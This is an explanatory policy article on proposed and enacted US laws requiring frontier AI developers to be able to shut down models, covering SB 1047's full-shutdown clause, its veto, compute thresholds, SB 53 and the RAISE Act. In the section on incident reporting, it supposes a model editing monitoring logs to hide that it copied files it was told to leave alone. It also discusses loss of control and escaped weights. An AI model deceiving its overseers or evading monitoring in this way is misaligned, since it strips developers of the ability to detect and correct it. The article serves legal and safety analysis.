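# Laws requiring frontier AI developers to be able to shut down their models

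## What a shutdown duty is, and who stops an AI system today

A shutdown duty, or capability duty, legally requires a company to be able to stop an AI system, even if no one ever orders a shutdown. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed such a duty for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. None of the proposals had become law by December 2026, and no other US law in force requires frontier developers to be able to shut down a model. No US statute on AI lets an official order a model shut down.

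The best-known proposals are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. In late November 2026 that bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

State frontier AI laws deal mostly with information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the newest and mirrors the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Oren Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found no American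 one that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The California and New York laws require developers to report critical safety incidents but give nobody the authority to interrupt the model during or after one.

Two other state laws impose related duties, but neither requires developers to be able to shut down their models. California's AI Transparency Act gives a company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Perez calls this the nearest American approach to a stop, but the system keeps running for every other licensee. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure. That duty falls on whoever deploys the system in the facility, not the company that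 trained the underlying model.

Officials can sometimes restrict a model under laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. Otherwise, the company that controls the relevant machine or account decides whether to stop the model.

### How a frontier model runs

Training a model means adjusting a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. The legal publication Lawfare puts the number of weights in the billions. It also notes the fact that matters most for shutdown, which is that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

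Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. When a user sends a question, specialised chips in a data centre combine it with the model's weights, which are stored as a very large set of files, to calculate a reply. A developer with many customers loads copies of the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and traffic software sends each request to a machine with room for it. If one data centre goes offline, the software sends requests to another. To stop the model, the developer therefore has to stop every copy from answering. This should be feasible on its own service, where it controls both the copies and the traffic software.

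Some customers buy access to a model from a compute operator, a cloud or data-centre company on whose machines a model is trained or run, rather than through the developer's own service. A full stop may then also need the operator's cooperation. Customers may also use a derivative, a copied, modified or further trained version of a model. For example, an insurer might pay for extra training on its own claims files. A derivative has its own weights, so stopping the original does not necessarily stop the derivative. SB 1047 therefore extended its shutdown clause to derivatives under the developer's control.

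A developer cannot fully shut down an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and which users can then run and modify without restriction. The developer can close its own service and ask websites to take the files down, but it cannot reach the copies already on other people's disks, even if a law requires it to.

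Agents add a different complication. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and take actions through tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system, with little human supervision. Perez gives the example of sending an email. The model only produces a request to send the message, and a separate program, which holds the password to the account, sends it. This second program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it, whatever the model produces, by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

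The customer's program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. The developer can stop the model from answering, but the customer's machine may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the customer shuts down its program, the model continues to serve everyone else. Perez counts at least six points at which someone could halt a running agent, and different parties typically control them. Halting the agent at any of these points does not recall messages it has sent or reverse payments it has made.

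### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The system does not have to resist being shut down to meet this definition.

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to keep its warehouses stocked. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model, and its instructions allow it to pass work to helper agents on rented servers. One Friday night it misreads weekly sales as daily sales and starts ordering seven times as much of everything as the warehouses need. The wholesaler's staff notice on Saturday and shut down the main program, but nobody has kept a list of the helpers, which go on ordering until Monday. Their requests look to the developer like any other customer's traffic. Nothing in the system hides or tries to keep itself running, but the staff's off switch stops only the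 main program.

Researchers define loss of control differently, so it is debatable whether the wholesaler's bad weekend qualifies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a much higher bar, and the wholesaler's case falls well short of it. The report's scenarios involve systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

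*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. One policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that even a chatbot bypassing one of its safeguards would technically count. It uses a three-band scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harm without national-level consequences, as in the wholesaler's case. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but still possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be.

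How a shutdown law defines loss of control affects when officials can act. If the law lets them step in at any deviation, they could order a widely used model stopped over a stock-keeping error. If they must wait until control is impossible to regain, nobody will be able to carry out the order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework for responding to catastrophic incidents on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". A power to order shutdowns is useful mainly before recovery becomes impossible.

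### What the phrase "kill switch" merges

Legislators and journalists call nearly all of this a "kill switch". Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave unclear who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The term covers very different things. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product, "Agent Kill Switch", with which a business can halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account. The same article covers a proposal for chips that would not run without a valid licence. A business would use the product routinely on its own agents, whereas licensed chips would give the licence issuer some control over other people's computers.

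Four things should be distinguished: the technical ability to stop an AI system, the duty to keep that ability, the power to order a stop, and the job of leading the whole response.

Ability is a factual matter of whether anyone can stop the system, at what point, how fast, and with what damage to people who depend on it. A developer serving a model from its own machines has considerable ability to stop it, but nobody can stop an open-weight model in general circulation. In the wholesaler's case, the developer could have refused the helpers' requests all along, but for two days it did not know there were any to refuse.

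A duty turns ability from something a company happens to have into something it must build and maintain. Voluntary commitments do not fill this gap at present. Perez read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found promises to delay or withhold development or deployment, with no provision for halting a model already running. The European Union does impose a duty, though on a different class of product. Its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build in a stop button or something similar. No public authority may press that button. (The European Commission can separately make a provider withdraw a general-purpose model from the market.)

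A public authority holds the power to issue a shutdown order, which is a binding instruction to stop or restrict a system. Someone has to decide which official holds that power and what evidence is enough to justify using it. South Korea's version is nearly the reverse of the European one. The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But on Perez's reading, the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could issue a valid order to a company that has no means of obeying it. The AI Kill Switch Act would create both the shutdown duty and the power to order a shutdown, in separate subsections.

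There is some evidence that the ability to stop an AI system and the authority to do so fail separately. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system, though in some of these a stop was possible. Where the harm was informational or economic, as with deepfakes and fraud, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The database covers AI of every kind and only harms that somebody reported, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models in particular. They do suggest that a law supplying only the ability or only the authority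 would leave many cases unaddressed.

Leadership is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a bill can omit it and still seem complete. Someone has to establish which companies are involved, decide what stops first, preserve evidence, warn the people affected and decide when the system may run again. An order to one developer does not cover these tasks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. The US government has the same problem internally. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives AI security tasks to five senior officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, but Perez points out that it names no lead among them.

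### First responders and lead responders

Leading the response to an incident is a job of its own. Suppose a machine operator on the night shift at a factory smells smoke, pulls the alarm, shuts the gas valve and reaches for an extinguisher. The operator is the first responder, meaning whoever detects an incident and acts on it first, and has that role because they were closest, not because anyone appointed them.

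Then the fire service arrives and its senior officer takes charge. The officer can clear the school next door, have the gas company shut off the street's supply, and keep the owner out of the building until it is safe. The fire service is the lead responder, meaning the public body with the authority and the duty to direct everyone's response. Safety rules require the factory's owner to maintain the alarm, the valve and the extinguisher, which is in effect a capability duty. That duty makes the first few minutes go better and may be enough for a small fire, but it gives the owner no authority over the school or the gas company.

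The comparison somewhat overstates what public officials can do. Firefighters bring their own water and can fight the fire themselves. Perez notes that officials responding to an AI incident cannot directly operate the controls that halt a system. They would have to work through the firms that hold those controls, and those firms know their own systems far better than any agency does. These are good reasons to rely mainly on company duties. But a developer has no authority over a rival developer, a compute operator or a customer in another industry, and in the wholesaler's case the customer noticed the problem while the developer controlled the switch that would have ended it.

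Proposals since 2024 have concentrated on the shutdown duty and, more recently, on the power to order a shutdown. Both apply to private firms, and it is unclear whether they can substitute for a lead responder or would only equip first responders better.

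## The full-shutdown clause in California's SB 1047, and its veto (2024)

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and comparably serious harms. Developers of the largest models would have had to test them for the ability to cause such harm, protect their weights from theft, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The shutdown duty took up only a few lines, but legislators rewrote its central definition at least three times between April and August, mostly to reduce how many copies a developer had to be able to stop.

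### What the final text required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to the governor applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that further trained an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

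Proposed section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives the developer controlled. A company that could close its public chatbot but not the copies running in its own research tools would not have met the requirement. The bill did not require a developer to be able to cut off a single customer or agent, which would have been enough for the food wholesaler with the runaway stock orders.

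Section 22603(a)(2)(A) required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. At that stage, a developer can show that it can halt a training run, but it can only plan how to stop a service that does not yet exist. For later stages, the bill required a yearly re-evaluation by the developer and, from 2026, a yearly audit by an outside firm.

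The bill did not define "promptly". The same section gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it set no deadline for a shutdown and did not require a drill. A developer could have argued that winding down a service over two days was prompt, while a prosecutor could have argued that it had to be done within an hour. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, lists developers' freedom to choose their own method of full shutdown among the bill's "important points". There is a reasonable case for this freedom, since companies' systems differ and a fixed method would soon be outdated. But the bill could have set a time limit or required a test without dictating the method. Without either, the auditors would have had to decide what counted as prompt.

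The bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure (22603(a)(2)(B)). For example, if a water company uses a model to sort alarms from its pumping stations and the model stops without warning, staff may miss a real alarm. But the bill did not require the water company to disclose what it used the model for, and no public body was responsible for telling developers which customers they could not safely cut off. A developer would therefore have had to judge the effects on other people's systems largely from its own customer records.

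The bill also let developers decide when to shut down their models. Section 22603(a)(3)(H) required a developer's written safety and security protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown, but the bill set no minimum conditions. Developers had to implement their protocols as written, so a company that ignored its own conditions would have broken the law. This gave the clause some force, but it also gave companies a reason to define the conditions narrowly. That incentive was partly offset because a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of rival developers. The public would have seen a version with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages removed, while the state's Attorney General could have requested the full text.

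Section 22604(a)(6) placed a parallel duty on compute operators. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The clause would have given a second company the means to stop a large training run if the developer could not or would not. It did not specify when the operator should do so or require the two companies to agree on a plan.

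The bill exempted a product or service from the developer's duties to the extent that those duties strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal government body. For instance, a military contract guaranteeing uninterrupted service might have overridden the shutdown duty for that customer.

### Enforcement without a shutdown order

Only the Attorney General could enforce these duties, by suing. A developer's civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A compute operator faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. For an operator that earned $100 million from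 a training run it had no means of stopping, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 0.05 per cent of that revenue.

The larger penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built a shutdown capability would have owed no civil penalty until such harm occurred or was imminent. Before then, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to comply, but enforcement would have depended on whether an auditor noticed the missing capability and whether the Attorney General thought it worth a lawsuit.

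Under SB 1047, no official could have ordered a shutdown. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance, but the board would have had no power over a running system. The Attorney General would have had to go to court over a violation of the act. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but left the decision to them, so a developer could have complied fully and still kept a dangerous model running.

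Earlier drafts came a little closer to giving public authorities the power to order a shutdown. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" among the remedies available to a court. The final text dropped those words but kept injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, although a lawsuit is a slow way to respond to an urgent incident.

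The April draft also included the beginnings of a public emergency plan. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have described the kinds of AI events likely to amount to a state of emergency and the actions the governor could order in response. A committee appointed by the Division would have advised the governor on when to proclaim an emergency. Neither body would have directed the response to an incident, but someone in government would have had to consider in advance who would direct it and with what powers. The final bill dropped the Division and both the planning and advisory tasks, but kept the duty on companies to be able to shut down their models.

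### How the open-weights objection changed the definition

The definition of full shutdown narrowed as follows.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | The covered model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| Amended 5 June 2024 | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or a compute operator, with an exception for some licences |
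| Proposed for the 18 June hearing | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final, August 2024 | Training, plus covered models and derivatives the developer controlled |

The bill defined "person" to include any individual, company or association, so the April text, read literally, required a developer to be able to stop copies of its model on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, called the requirement a "kill switch" and took it to cover all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot meet this requirement, because a user could remove any remote off switch the company added to the software that runs them.

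The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, argued that the shutdown requirement and the threat of liability for uses beyond a developer's control would impede open release. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the June hearing, reproduces the Chamber's argument.

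By then legislators had tried to meet the objection with an exception for models supplied under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated, meaning a take-it-or-leave-it licence of the kind that usually comes with downloadable weights. The Chamber replied that the exception was too hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The drafting was indeed unclear, because the text never mentioned open weights and readers had to infer that it was about them.

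The Assembly committee replaced the exception with a simpler test based on control. In its analysis, the committee explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware on which a model trained or ran, rather than into the model. It also assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The June proposal applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, but the final text also applied them to the covered model.

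The original objection persisted even after the bill's wording changed. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that a mandatory kill switch would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. By then the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down a copy on a programmer's own machine. Her concern still applied to programmers who relied on a copy hosted by the developer, though any company can withdraw a hosted product without a law requiring that ability.

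The bill could still have discouraged open release in another way. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, even derivatives they did not control, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company publishing weights would therefore have been responsible for modifications it could not foresee or reverse. The bill's supporters could reply that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, and that the final text excluded harm from information a person could reasonably find elsewhere. A customer that spent more than $10 million on sufficiently extensive retraining would also have taken over the developer's duties. These limits weaken the objection considerably but do not remove it, because much cheaper retraining can remove a model's safeguards. The Assembly analysis cited OpenAI's statement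 that 50 to 100 training examples were enough to start changing how its models behaved.

The control test made the duty possible to obey, but it also excluded the cases in which a shutdown would be hardest and perhaps most needed. The bill counted the theft or "escape" of a model's weights as a safety incident, which the developer would have had 72 hours to report. But the developer would have had no duty to be able to shut down the stolen or escaped copy, because it no longer controlled that copy. Better drafting could not have solved this, because a law cannot give a developer access to a computer held by a thief.

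The compute operator's duty would have filled part of the gap, because the operator would have needed the means to switch off a very large rented cluster running a stolen model. But the duty covered only customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a model takes much less than training one. A stolen or downloaded copy on a modest number of rented machines could have fallen outside everyone's shutdown duty. For open-weight models, then, the bill relied almost entirely on the developer's risk assessment before release.

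The bill never defined "controlled", which also created difficulties for models that had not escaped. For example, a developer might license a model to a cloud company that runs it on its own machines and sells access to its own customers. The developer may have a contractual right to withdraw the model but no technical means of doing so. It is unclear whether the developer controls that copy in the bill's sense.

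The definition of a derivative seems to contain a mistake as well. It includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that have had further training of up to 3×10^25 operations "the cost of which … exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the definition leaves out copies whose further training cost ten million dollars or less. On that reading, if an insurer had spent $50,000 retraining a model on its claims files, the shutdown definition would not have covered that version, even on the developer's own servers. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the June proposal had no cost condition and the section-by-section summary treats any modified version as a derivative. A court might have read the clause more broadly.

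### The wider argument over the bill

Many opponents objected to the bill's vagueness. The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to follow "industry best practices" and the work of "standards setting organizations" when nobody had settled which ones qualified. Wiener answered that the wording was intentionally open because the field would keep changing. The Senate committee partly agreed with the critics, calling the language "arguably overly vague". The final version only required developers to consider such guidance. Legislators did much less to clarify the shutdown clause, which kept the word "promptly" from April to August.

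The coalition also criticized an exemption in the early drafts that let a developer avoid many of the duties, including the shutdown duty, by certifying that its planned model would have no hazardous capabilities. The coalition called this a "catch-22", because a company cannot test a model it has not trained. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could make such a finding, and could go ahead with safeguards if they could not make one. The Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and abolished the exemption, so the shutdown duty applied to every covered model.

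The coalition argued that the bill would burden responsible developers of capable models with costs while missing small but malicious ones. The Assembly committee answered that the requirements were "not onerous" and affected only models that cost over $100 million to train. The Senate committee added that leading companies had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023. The Senate committee's point is persuasive for testing and security, but the promises it listed did not include an ability to shut models down. The coalition's complaint was about the cost of the whole bill, so it is hard to tell from this exchange how expensive the shutdown capability would have been. A developer serving a model from its own machines already needs most of the same controls to update or withdraw it, which suggests a modest cost. A tested procedure that spared critical infrastructure would have cost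 more.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, wrote that it forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The Senate committee responded by citing the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach", and Bengio called it a major step towards what he had recommended to legislators. Their support shows that concern about severe harm was respectable among experts, but it does not settle whether the shutdown clause would have helped, and neither endorsement mentioned the clause.

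Other researchers opposed the bill, including Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Van der Watt reports in *California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 AI safety bill* that LeCun publicly thanked the governor for the veto. Meta also opposed the bill. It released the weights of its Llama models at the time, so it had more to lose than most from liability for what other people did with a model.

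OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating frontier models. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should do so because of the models' importance to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener had already said, when he introduced the bill, that Congress was "paralyzed" and that no state was better equipped to act. Kwon's argument has some merit for shutdown in particular, because a full shutdown in California would cut off users everywhere, and it would be inconvenient if fifty states interpreted "promptly" differently. But his argument depends on a federal law, and there was none in 2024 or in December 2026.

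Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if it was amended. After legislators made several of the changes it had sought, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor on 21 August that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. This was the most favourable view expressed by any of the three companies.

Some supporters wanted a stronger bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for independent audits and said that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". The final text required outside audits but let the companies choose the conditions for a shutdown.

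### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final text on 28 August 2024 (by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*), and the Senate passed it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was how the bill chose which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI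 systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not mention the shutdown clause or argue that California should leave the matter to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto is therefore poor evidence either that a governor would reject a shutdown duty or that Newsom would have signed one on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the clause in the bill that reached him as covering only models that companies "directly control". By then, much of the controversy had shifted to other issues.

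His second criticism favors regulating by use, which makes sense for many duties but is awkward for shutdown. A model that helps doctors choose drug doses should be tested more than one that writes birthday cards, but a developer may serve both uses from the same copies of one model. If that model has a dangerous fault, the developer needs to be able to stop those copies whatever they are being used for. A rule based on use could put a shutdown duty on a hospital and none on the developer, the only company able to stop the model everywhere.

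The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded jointly the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised further work on legislation. California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, the following year, but it does not include a shutdown requirement.

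### Which models the threshold would have missed

Newsom's complaint about the threshold was partly a prediction, and some evidence on it was available by the end of 2026. Wiener had chosen 10^26 operations because more computing power in training tends to produce a more capable model, and because the largest models of early 2024 had used only about 10^25. Based on tests, he thought those models were not yet dangerous but much larger ones might be. The threshold would therefore cover the next generation of models and exempt smaller ones. It also matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI.

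The Chamber of Commerce coalition warned that computing-power thresholds would become obsolete within a year. The Assembly committee thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of critical harm, and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at that lower level. It also accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless. Training methods were improving, so a given amount of computing power was likely to produce more capable models each year.

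In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this had happened with its own models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and notes that the company later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Counting that stage would therefore not push these models over the threshold.

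Under SB 1047, none of the models trained with less than 10^26 operations would have been a covered model in its own right. Anthropic would not have had to keep the ability to shut them down, write down the conditions for doing so, have them audited or report incidents involving them. Owning a larger model would not have changed this, because the duties applied only to each covered model and its derivatives. A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs would not have counted as a derivative, since it is not a copy.

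The bill might still have covered Anthropic's biggest models, since the company's statement was about "most" Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov observed that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most powerful models, having used more than 10^26 operations, and thought the same was probably true of Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability for the most powerful models but missed many others, including some that were at the frontier when released. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic, and other developers' models may have exceeded the threshold more often. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but does not have their figures, IT之家 reports.

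The bill allowed updates to its thresholds, but they would have been too late and too limited. It fixed the compute threshold at 10^26 operations until January 2027. After that, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed it, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

That $100 million minimum would have made a lower threshold almost useless. When he introduced the bill, Wiener estimated that 10^26 operations would cost a little over $100 million, or about one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, so it would still have been exempt if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25. Computing power also tends to get cheaper. If the price halved, a developer would need 2×10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and the bill's effective threshold would have doubled without a vote. The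 Assembly committee noticed part of this problem in June 2024 and said that the legislature might have to revisit the cost figure.

The April draft would have done more to cover models trained more efficiently. Under that text, a model was also covered if its developer had used enough computing power that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Many of the Claude models of 2026 would very likely have met that test, given how far training methods had advanced in two years. But the coalition complained that nobody could tell what the test meant in practice, and the Senate committee agreed that it lacked clarity, since the bill did not say who would choose the benchmarks. By June, the $100 million minimum had replaced the performance test, which made the rule easier for developers to apply but removed the only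 provision that accounted for better training methods.

Outsiders would have struggled to notice the problem because companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude models required. The bill relied on each developer to make a reasonable assessment of its own training costs, and a company that concluded its model fell below the threshold had nothing to file. The Attorney General might therefore have assumed that the law covered a well-known model when it did not. This is close to the false sense of security that Newsom described, although he was concerned about small, specialised models, and the ones Anthropic disclosed were general-purpose products near the frontier.

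The flaw is in the coverage rule, and a legislature could attach the shutdown duty to a different test. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A lower threshold would cover many of the models SB 1047 would have missed, unless a cost minimum excluded them, but it too would go out of date if efficiency kept improving. Performance measures also miss things. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, when a model learns to write code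 and solve scientific problems.

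## What was enacted instead (2025 to mid-2026)

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first American statute written specifically for frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. It does not require any developer to be able to shut down a model. Perez notes that the only injunction in the act protects whistleblowers, so it gives a judge no basis for ordering a shutdown, whereas SB 1047 probably would have given one.

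Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York soon used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on replacing much of it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

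### Reporting a model that deceives its developer

Both laws define "critical safety incident" in the same words. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened. It covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control if either leads to death or injury, and a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

The definition also covers deception, even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's staff use a model to maintain their monitoring software, and the model edits the logs to hide that it has been copying files it was told to leave alone. The developer might well have to report this.

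This part of the definition is the most useful for stopping a system early, because it can warn officials before the damage is done. But the developer has to notice the deception and judge how much it adds to the risk. The rest of the definition is narrower than SB 1047's, which covered any theft or escape of a model's weights. Under the new laws, stolen weights count only once they have led to death, injury or a disaster, or if the theft involved a model deceiving its developer. The food wholesaler's runaway orders would not count.

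The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set out the duties that follow a reportable incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Office that receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
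| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| What the receiving office must do | Review the report | Review the report and consider sending it to the Attorney General |

Fifteen days is a long time when an incident is still unfolding. The 24-hour rule suits emergencies better, but it lets the developer decide which authority is appropriate. One company might call the police and another a public health agency, and neither law specifies who would then take charge.

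Both offices must review the reports developers send them and may pass them to other government bodies, so Perez slightly overstates the point in writing that the statutes do not say what the recipient should do with a report. New York's law lists matters to consider when passing reports on, such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. But neither law explains what a review involves or sets a deadline for it, and neither lets the office order anything as a result. An official who concluded from a report that a model was dangerous could call the developer and alert an agency with other powers, if there was one.

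New York's legislators may have expected less from reporting than California's did, judging by a small difference in drafting. California's legislators wrote that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The matching sentence in New York's law has only "monitor effectively". Neither sentence creates a duty, but New York's more accurately describes what both laws provide.

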